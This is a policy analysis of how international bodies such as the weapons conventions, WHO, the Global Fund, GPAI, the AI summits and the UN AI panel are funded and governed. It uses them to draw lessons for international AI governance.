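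The consensus rule gives every party a veto, and a few have used it to hold up measures that most others support. Defenders of the rule answer that cooperation between states rests on consent. They have a point about verification, because a majority could vote for inspections but could not make Russia or the United States admit the inspectors.

### The chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans another category of dual-use weapon, but it has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with inspectors and assessed contributions.

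| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | about 500 |
| Budget in 2017 | $1.1 million | about €67 million |
| Industry inspections in a typical year before the pandemic | none | 241 |
| If consensus fails | no decision | two-thirds vote on most matters |
| Penalty for long arrears | none | loss of vote |

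Part of the difference comes from the weapons themselves. Armies need chemical weapons in large quantities, so inspectors had large stocks to count. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors had watched them destroy all of it by 2023. No comparable stocks of biological agents exist for inspectors to find. But the OPCW also inspects ordinary chemical plants, where the dual-use problem is much closer to the one in biology, and the United States accepted those inspections.

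Chemical and drug companies also had different interests. Chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the US Senate to approve it. One reason was that the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. American producers feared losing up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Drug companies did not face a similar loss if the biological protocol failed.

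Timing may have mattered most. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to destroy their ageing stocks, and they made the organisation part of the treaty. A country could not join without accepting inspectors, dues and majority voting. The biological treaty's parties have had to try to add an institution later, when every country already enjoys the benefits of the ban and any of them can block the change.

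Majority voting allowed OPCW members to overrule Russia and Iran in 2018, when they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The inspection system still has limits. Syria hid part of its stock after joining the treaty, and in the treaty's first 25 years no country used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

### What this means for AI

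AI resembles biology more than chemistry in the ways that made the protocol difficult. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers, and models, like germs, are easy to multiply. A treaty that banned only harmful uses would require inspectors to judge intentions. Limits on computing power would be easier to check but would also restrict harmless work.

Private companies develop most advanced AI, and they could decide whether a treaty wins domestic support. Like drug companies, they have trade secrets to protect from inspectors. Before negotiating a treaty, governments could hold practice inspections with a few willing companies to find out what inspectors can learn without seeing a model's weights or training methods.

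The chemical weapons treaty suggests that governments should settle an AI body's staff, dues and voting rules in its founding agreement. But if negotiators had insisted on this for biological weapons in 1972, there might have been no treaty. Guthrie credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. At the time, though, many armed forces doubted that such weapons were worth having. Governments have no such doubts about advanced AI, so a military AI ban without inspectors would probably restrain them much less.

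## The World Health Organization and the Global Fund

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has 194 member states and works on almost every aspect of health, from air pollution to vaccines. It can adopt binding rules on disease outbreaks for its members. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for work on three diseases and has no legal power over any country. The United States was long the largest donor to both. In November 2025 it promised the Global Fund $4.6 billion over three years. Two months later it left WHO with about $260 million in dues unpaid.

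### How dues fell to a sixth of the budget

WHO's members owe it dues, called assessed contributions, on a scale based on the UN's, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, approves the scale every two years. In 1970 dues paid for about 80% of WHO's spending. In the early 1980s the Assembly stopped raising them faster than inflation, and from 1993 it rarely raised them at all. But governments kept giving WHO new tasks, and those that cared most about a task paid for it with voluntary contributions. By the early 1990s voluntary contributions made up 54% of the budget, according to Brown, Cueto and Fee (2006), historians of public health. By 2020–21 dues covered only 16% of the budget.

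Donors had reasons for this besides saving money. Some thought WHO was badly run, and some disliked how it spent the money it controlled. Earmarking let donors avoid paying for work they opposed. In 1985 the United States withheld its dues, partly in protest at a programme that encouraged countries to buy from a short list of essential drugs. American drug companies opposed the programme.

Earmarking also shifted WHO's priorities towards those of its donors. A WHO working group of member states complained of "pockets of poverty", programmes that stay short of money while others have plenty. Suppose an agency budgets $100 million each for malaria and heart disease, and donors earmark $120 million for malaria and $60 million for heart disease. The agency is $20 million short overall, but its heart disease programme is $40 million short.

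In 2025, WHO was $210 million short of its approved budget but forecast an operating deficit of $581 million, including $317 million for the salaries of existing staff. It attributed the difference mainly to donors tying most of the available money to specific uses. Think Global Health reported in 2026 that, of $2.5 billion in pledges that went to WHO's programme budget, only 8% was fully flexible or tied to a broad theme.

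Noncommunicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease cause about three-quarters of deaths worldwide, but few donors earmark money for them. *WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (Stuckler et al., 2008) found that WHO allocated 87% of its 2006–07 disease budget to infectious diseases and 12% to noncommunicable ones. Donors can reasonably answer that infections, unlike heart attacks, cross borders, so death counts are a poor guide to where international money does the most good. But if that is the reason, member states could have agreed on the priority in the World Health Assembly, without donors earmarking money for it.

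### Raising the dues

In May 2022, members adopted a target to reverse the decline by raising dues to 50% of WHO's core budget by 2030–31 at the latest, according to *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Down To Earth's *Countries agree to sustainably finance WHO amid COVID-19 pandemic* put the increase at about $600 million a year. Dues were then about $480 million a year, so the increase would bring them to about $1.08 billion.

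The Assembly raised dues by 20% in May 2023 and by another 20% in May 2025. If it does the same for each of the two budgets that remain before the deadline, members will owe:

$480 million × 1.2⁴ ≈ $995 million a year

That would be fairly close to the target if every member state paid. But the United States was due to pay 22% of the total, and without its share WHO would collect about $776 million. The American exit has already cancelled out the second increase, which was worth about $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. The US owed about $130 million a year in 2024 and 2025.

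Dues can still hold up better than donations when a government cuts spending. By August 2026 Germany was planning further cuts to its global health funding, but its assessed contribution to WHO was set to rise slightly (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). A German official, Björn Kümmel, had chaired the group that recommended the 2022 target.

### The American exit

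President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The US government blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states' political influence, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The United States now plans to work on disease surveillance directly with other countries.

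The US also complained of unfair costs. It gave WHO more than $1.2 billion in 2022–23, while China gave about $156 million, Polskie Radio reported. But only about a fifth of the US total was dues, and the rest was voluntary.

WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. WHO therefore says that the withdrawal is incomplete until the US pays its debts, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Rigby and Farge's *US withdraws from the World Health Organisation* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters the law does not require payment before departure. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly suspended American voting rights for its 2027 meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's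 *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. The US did not attend the 2026 meeting and does not intend to rejoin.

WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It halved its top management team and reduced the number of headquarters departments from 76 to 34. It has lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, about a quarter, according to 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*.

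Because the US had earmarked so much of its money, its departure hurt some programmes far more than others. In 2024–25, the US had provided 34% of WHO's funding for health emergencies, about half of its funding for tuberculosis, and 75% of its funding for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo. WHO could not easily fill these gaps with money from other donors, who had also earmarked theirs. At the 2026 Assembly, which met during an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo, delegates warned that staff cuts were weakening WHO's ability to respond to crises, Health Policy Watch reported.

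In May 2025, China promised WHO $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, there was no public record of any payment, according to 林's article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Taiwan is in a dispute with China over its exclusion from WHO, and the lack of a public record does not prove that China paid nothing. But even full payment would give WHO $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $600 million the US used to give.

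WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied in September 2026 that the organisation was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti. By May, WHO had reduced the funding gap in its 2026–27 budget from $1.79 billion to $1.05 billion, largely by cutting staff. A quarter of the budget was still unfunded.

### What WHO can declare

The Assembly can adopt some health regulations by majority vote, and they bind every member that does not opt out in time. Few international bodies can make law this way. The most important of these rules are the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after China at first concealed an outbreak of SARS, a deadly lung disease.

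A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries, and ask the government to confirm them. After consulting an expert committee, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", even if the affected country objects. Governments have delegated real authority to the Director-General, since a declaration can damage a country's trade and tourism.

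WHO's recommendations in an emergency are not binding, and it cannot enter a country without permission or punish one that hides an outbreak. In early 2020 many governments restricted travel against WHO's advice. In 2021 Chinese authorities refused to give an international team raw data on the first COVID-19 patients.

WHO also cannot protect countries that follow the rules. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Governments may therefore hesitate to report the next outbreak.

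Some experts want WHO to have inspection powers like the IAEA's. Opponents want to keep international officials out of decisions about borders and lockdowns, and warn that the threat of inspection might make some governments hide outbreaks more carefully. In July 2025 the US rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations on grounds of sovereignty, although the amendments gave WHO no power to impose lockdowns.

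### An agreement with a missing annex

COVID-19 led governments to negotiate a separate treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, without the United States. It commits countries to prepare for pandemics and to share medical products more fairly, and it states that WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns or vaccination.

Countries cannot yet sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement because they have not finished its annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs, and in return get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

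This dispute predates COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 governments agreed on a system under which influenza vaccine makers sign contracts with WHO and help pay for pandemic preparations. Many developing countries want similar contracts for other diseases.

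More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the European Union and other industrialised countries warned that strict obligations from the earliest stages of research could slow science, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks by a year and also asked negotiators to develop legally binding contracts.

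Negotiators are now considering two main proposals. African countries want each country or region to keep its own samples and data, and want companies to sign a benefit-sharing contract before they get access. The EU wants to link existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different routes of access for different users. The strongest objection to the African plan is that manufacturers may obtain genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

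Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not produced an annex. After the latest round, in November 2026, the Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan three more rounds before the Assembly meets in May 2027. Even if they succeed, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

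### A board that shares power with donors

Donors created the Global Fund in 2002, when antiretroviral drugs were keeping people with HIV alive in rich countries but reaching few people in Africa. They set it up outside the UN, partly because they wanted an organization that was faster than WHO and easier to control.

The Global Fund's board has 20 votes, split into two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The other group has seven seats for developing countries and three for civil society, including one for people living with HIV, tuberculosis or malaria. The board tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of each group, so when everyone votes, four members of either group can block it. In WHO's Assembly, the largest contributor has one vote among 194.

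The Fund divides most of its money among countries according to their income and how badly the diseases affect them. In each country a committee of officials, charities, patients and others writes an application, and independent experts review it. The Fund has no offices in the countries it supports, so it hires local firms to check spending and results. It can reduce or stop payments if a programme performs badly.

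Donors to the Global Fund mostly give to a common pool and let the board allocate it. They accept this because the Fund's mandate already limits what the money can buy, and because they help make the decisions. WHO's mandate is so broad that a donor who wants to pay for tuberculosis treatment has to earmark the money. In *Governing Global Health* (2017), Chelsea Clinton and Devi Sridhar partly attribute the growth of both voluntary funding and newer bodies such as the Global Fund to donors' wish to steer and monitor their money.

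### Lives saved and how to count them

The Global Fund (2026) says that its partnership has helped save 72 million lives since 2002. The estimate comes from models that compare actual deaths with the number expected without treatment and prevention. The total covers national programmes in the countries where the Fund works, so it includes lives saved with money from their governments and other donors. *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (McCoy et al., 2013) criticised the Fund's earlier estimates for this reason and because poor countries often have weak data on deaths.

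The Fund's contribution is still very large by any plausible estimate. It provides well over half of all international money for tuberculosis and malaria. Some of its results are also easier to count than deaths avoided. In 2025, despite the cuts in aid, countries it supports put more than a million more people on HIV treatment, according to *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (Cullinan, 2026).

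The Global Fund can count patients on treatment, but WHO has no comparable figure for most of its work. Its regulations may have stopped an outbreak from spreading, but nobody can count the people who would otherwise have fallen ill. Its advice on which flu strains to put in vaccines helps every country, including those that pay nothing. A minister defending spending in parliament will find it easier to point to patients on treatment. The proposed Global Fund on AI borrows the Fund's name, but it will also need results that donors can count.

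This explanation only partly fits American behaviour. The US pledge of $4.6 billion to the Global Fund is about $1.5 billion a year, nearly 12 times the dues it refused to pay WHO. But the US cited COVID-19 and Chinese influence as its reasons for leaving WHO, and it had previously given WHO large sums for programmes it could steer. The government's anger at WHO probably explains the timing of its exit, while the Fund's narrow purpose and donor seats help explain why it kept American support.

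### Does earmarking harm performance?

The best statistical evidence against earmarking comes from outside health. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compared World Bank projects with different amounts of earmarked money and found that earmarking raised supervision costs and lowered project performance, because staff had to satisfy each donor's reporting rules. Donors may also earmark money for harder projects, which could explain some of the lower performance, and such a study can only partly rule this out. WHO's salary gap in 2025 is further evidence of earmarking's drawbacks, but it is weak evidence about results for patients.

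Earmarked funding has also had successes, most clearly against polio. Donors have earmarked billions of dollars for the eradication campaign that WHO helps lead, and cases have fallen by more than 99% since it began in 1988. The money also helped with other diseases. When Ebola reached Nigeria in 2014, officials used staff and an emergency centre from the polio programme to trace contacts, and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases. But WHO came to depend on polio money for staff who did much other work, so success against polio threatened the funding for those staff.

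Earmarking seems to do the least harm when many donors fund one large goal that members already share, such as eradicating polio. It does more harm when hundreds of separate grants each come with their own conditions and paperwork. The Global Fund avoids much of that paperwork by pooling its donors' money, so its success is stronger evidence for a narrow mandate than for earmarking.

Bodies with a narrow focus also create problems. A clinic may receive drugs for HIV but none for high blood pressure, and a health ministry may have to report to several funds, each with its own rules. The Global Fund has responded by spending part of its money on laboratories, supply chains and health workers that serve patients with any disease. In 2026 WHO's members began a joint review of the global health system. They noted that the growing number of health bodies had led to fragmentation and duplication,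 according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

### When the donors retreat

Every three years the Global Fund estimates how much money it needs and asks donors for pledges, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund does. For 2027–2029 it asked for $18 billion, which it said would help save up to 23 million lives. At a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion, which was 63% of the target and 28% less than the $15.7 billion they had pledged three years earlier. France and some other donors had not yet announced their pledges. The Global Fund (2026) reported later contributions, including an extra 70 million kronor (about $7 million) from Sweden in June 2026.

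The United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, which accounts for about a third of the fall. Germany reduced its pledge from €1.3 billion to €1 billion, and Britain from £1 billion to £850 million. Ibrahim judged in *The Global Fund at a Crossroads* that the total was substantial but too small for the Fund to keep working as it had.

Donors can also fail to pay what they pledge. In 2025 the Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had agreed with countries, because it could not be sure donors would pay in time. It had faced a similar shortage in 2011, after the financial crisis and reports of fraud in some of its grants. That year it cancelled an entire round of new funding. Gavi, a similar fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, asked for $11.9 billion in 2025 and raised a little over $9 billion after the United States announced it would stop contributing.

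American rules can spread one donor's cuts to the rest of the Fund's income. For most of the Fund's history, US law has limited American contributions to 33% of the total. If *O* is what all other donors give, the most the US can give, *U*, is:

*U* = 0.33(*U* + *O*), so *U* ≈ 0.49*O*

This rule allowed the US to give more when other donors did, which gave those donors a good reason to increase their contributions. It also lowers the American limit by $49 million if other donors cut their contributions by $100 million.

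## Voluntary AI initiatives: the Global Partnership on AI and the AI summits

The first international AI bodies asked far less of governments than WHO or the Global Fund does. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began work in June 2020, created no legal obligations and by 2024 asked each member for €54,000 a year. At the AI summits, which began in 2023, governments are asked only to attend and consider signing a declaration. GPAI lost its independence after four years. The summits have grown, but their most useful results have come from work that a few governments, especially the UK's, paid staff to do between meetings.

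### A panel that became a partnership

In December 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI. They had the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind, according to Andrew Wyckoff, a former head of the OECD's science and technology directorate. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), he recalls that every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The US joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC, so the panel became the Global Partnership on AI.

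The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat, which organised meetings. Centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo, supported the experts who did the substantive work. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members shared the secretariat's cost equally through voluntary contributions and could leave by sending a letter.

Equal shares kept the budget small, because a sum that Senegal could afford raised very little from the United States. If all 29 members paid their share in 2024, the secretariat received:

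29 × €54,000 ≈ €1.57 million a year

The Montreal centre alone probably had more. The Canadian and Quebec governments promised it up to C$15 million over five years (Government of Canada, 2019), or about €2 million a year. Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists C$8.8 million in federal spending between 2020 and 2025 for a new international AI organisation in Montreal, almost certainly the same centre. France and Japan paid for the other two.

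GPAI's 150 unpaid experts completed 18 projects in 2023, according to its *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). The projects included work on standard licences for AI data and models, and guidance for governments that buy AI systems. GPAI was slower to address urgent questions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American officials asked for a quick analysis of generative AI. The experts held a town hall meeting on the subject in May 2023.

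Wyckoff thinks GPAI produced few useful results because its experts and governments disagreed about its purpose. Many experts expected to shape policy, while governments wanted practical tools and kept policy for themselves. The terms of reference support him here, since members had agreed that GPAI would not develop "high-level AI norms or policy".

### Why GPAI merged with the OECD

GPAI's own record gives an administrative reason for the merger. Canada, France and the OECD had an agreement to host the secretariat that was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the old agreement by six months. A working group then gave them the choice of moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging GPAI with the OECD's own AI work. They chose the merger in March 2024, and GPAI's executive council approved the final plan on 26 June, four days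 before the extension ran out. According to GPAI (2024), the merger would also save money by ending the overlap between two secretariats.

That record doesn't settle why the 2023 talks failed. Wyckoff argues that Canada and France controlled the expert work, so other members felt little ownership of it. He adds that governments found it nearly impossible to give money to a centre that belonged to another government. GPAI's founders had also attracted members by leading them to expect minimal dues, and the uncertain income led to high staff turnover. The budgets fit his account, but Wyckoff is a former OECD official who was praising an OECD takeover. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) pointed instead to weak American support and little Chinese involvement. This may explain why GPAI had little influence, but not why the hosting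 talks broke down.

The merger gave GPAI a steadier income by, in effect, replacing voluntary contributions with mostly assessed ones. The OECD's core budget, which members' dues fund, now pays for most of the secretariat. The six GPAI members outside the OECD when the merger took effect owed €20,000 each, or only €120,000 a year in total. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is three to four times what GPAI's equal shares could have raised.

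In exchange, members gave up majority voting. The old GPAI could take most decisions by a two-thirds vote, while the merged body needs consensus. At its first ministerial council, in Belgrade in December 2024, every delegation supported the proposed declaration, but the council could not adopt it that day because one delegation needed more time to get approval at home, according to GPAI (2025).

The OECD hoped lower fees would bring in developing countries, especially from Africa. When OECD (2024) announced the merger, the partnership had 44 countries. It now has 46 and the EU, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The two newcomers, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both rich, and Senegal is still the only African member. The United States remains a member, although it has left many other international bodies.

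### Four summits, four subjects

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak started the summit series in November 2023, when governments were alarmed by the speed of AI progress. Each host since then has changed the summit's name and subject.

| Summit | Countries that signed the main declaration | Notable refusals | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | none | the International AI Safety Report |
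| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | China | companies' safety frameworks, the network of AI safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 | United States, Britain | Current AI, a foundation |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 and the EU | none in the G7 | too early to tell |

At Bletchley Park, governments discussed the dangers of the most capable models. The United States and China both signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release.

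The Seoul summit kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Governments promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks and to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part but did not sign.

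The thresholds received little attention in Paris. President Macron called his meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in France. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the other leaders against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, saying the text was vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The main new institution was Current AI, a foundation that began with $400 million from governments, philanthropists and companies to develop AI in the public interest.

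India's AI Impact Summit moved further from the summits' original subject. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a "decisive shift" from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The declaration contained no concrete commitments but listed voluntary projects, such as pooling research capacity across countries, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The first count listed 86 countries and two organisations as signatories, and more joined within days. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the EU. TIME reported that China endorsed the declaration but was almost absent from the summit.

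Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028.

### Why the subject keeps changing

The host of an AI summit pays for it, invites the guests and leads the drafting of the declaration. These roles let the host set the agenda for about a year. The summits have no permanent staff to carry unfinished work to the next meeting, so the thresholds promised in Seoul could lapse in Paris without any government having to say it had abandoned them.

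Hosts also want something for their money, and a summit brings a government more public attention than a donation to a trust fund. TIME judged that the Paris and New Delhi summits were as much trade fairs and advertisements for the host as diplomacy. When Switzerland first considered hosting, the Swiss Federal Council openly listed a stronger position as a research and innovation hub among the benefits. It expects to spend nearly six million francs on the two-day summit in Geneva and says that sponsors will have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The expected cost is not far below what the IPCC spent in the whole of 2025.

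A permanent secretariat alone would not have kept the summits focused on safety. President Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris meeting, and his government's views on AI differed from its predecessor's. The number of countries signing also tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and many of the newcomers worry more about access to AI than about catastrophic risks. But staff could at least have reported what had become of earlier promises. By late 2026 some leaders wanted to return to the original subject, so Barbados and António Guterres arranged a separate summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for 23 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

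### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to support a report on what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of modern AI, chairs it. According to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat through the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The report has no dues or trust fund of its own, so it depends heavily on the British government.

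The International AI Safety Report has been produced several times faster than an IPCC assessment. Bengio's team published an interim edition for the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026.

The team can work at this speed partly because governments do not approve the text. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation, including China's, to take part.

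Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, as they do at the IPCC, so they are freer to ignore its findings. The United States backed the first full edition but declined to back the second. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) listed 30 countries on the advisory panel, one more than the February edition that followed. The loss of US backing did little harm, since no government could block publication, but it deprived the report of public support from the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

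The report's reliance on Britain has protected it from the budget fights that hold up the IPCC, but the British government could also end it in a single spending review. A British minister looking for savings could now argue that the UN's new Panel does much the same job.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test models and develop better ways of testing them. Other governments followed, and in Seoul several agreed to work together. On 21 November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members, which did not include China, came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

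In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model to see whether separate teams would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. In 2025 network members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, leaked private data or helped with fraud.

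These tests were useful groundwork, because governments cannot agree on a safety threshold if their laboratories measure the same model differently. But the institutes ran the first two exercises on models that anyone could download, so they did not need a company's consent and learned nothing about the more capable models that companies kept on their own servers.

The network depends on what each government gives its own institute, and the amounts vary widely. Britain started with £100 million, while the American institute received about $10 million for its first year and Canada promised C$50 million over five years. If an institute loses its national budget, the network has no common fund to replace the money.

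National politics affects the network just as directly. In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and that June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Members said the change reflected their long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reported. They may also have wanted a name the American government would accept.

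The network's new name sounds more modest, but the institutes kept working on how to test models. Members later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. A technical network can apparently survive a change of government that would have ended a more political one.

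### What the pledges were worth

Supporters say voluntary initiatives are fast, attract people with technical skills, and bring in countries and companies that would refuse a treaty. Much of this is true. Governments went from the Bletchley declaration to a working network of institutes in about a year, whereas parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued about verification since the 1990s. Britain's institute hired researchers from leading AI companies, which a UN office with a hiring freeze would struggle to do. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, probably because it imposed no obligations.

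The companies' pledges have a mixed record. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies that had agreed to early testing had not given the British institute access to their models before release. Later that year the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release. Access had improved, but each company still decided which models to hand over and when.

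About a dozen of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul had published a safety framework by the Paris summit, their own deadline. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled during 2025, although their effectiveness remained uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company facing competitors has reason to want that option, but the option is also the main weakness of a voluntary commitment.

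The signatories in Seoul created no body to decide whether a company has broken its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a party that misses a target has to explain itself to a committee.

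Governments have mostly avoided breaking their pledges by keeping them vague. Of their more specific promises, they kept the one to support a science report, which Britain funded and Bengio took responsibility for. They dropped the one on risk thresholds, which no government or official had taken charge of.

Even so, the company pledges gave legislators something to copy. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as the companies had promised in Seoul, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The pledges seem to have made the law easier to write, because the larger companies could hardly claim that it was impossible to do what they had already agreed to do. American companies have continued to make voluntary promises, most recently in the White House Accord of September 2026, though critics fear that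 such promises help companies put off binding rules.

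## The UN's AI panel, dialogue and proposed fund

The UN's Panel on AI research and its Dialogue on AI governance answer to all 193 member states and should continue from year to year, whereas each AI summit depends on its host. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help poorer countries use and develop the technology. By early December 2026, the Panel had published a preliminary report and at least two shorter briefs, the Dialogue had met once, and the Fund did not yet exist.

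### Forty experts and a two-day meeting

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets out in under four pages what the Panel and the Dialogue may do. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or an employer. The Secretary-General draws up a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

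The members assess existing research, as the IPCC's authors do, but publish a summary report every year instead of every five to seven years. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the members could write, if the evidence supported it, that outside testers find more faults in AI models than developers do, but they could not recommend that governments require outside testing. They can publish shorter "thematic briefs" at any time, and their two co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

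Neither body may deal with military AI. This limit probably made the resolution easier to pass, because governments already argue about autonomous weapons in other UN meetings, but it prevents the Panel from studying one of the uses of AI that most worry many governments. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2026, Guterres seemed to overlook the limit when he said he hoped the Panel would clarify how AI was being used in weapons.

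The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two diplomats chair it and write a non-binding summary. The chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation in which governments first decided to create the panel and the Dialogue.

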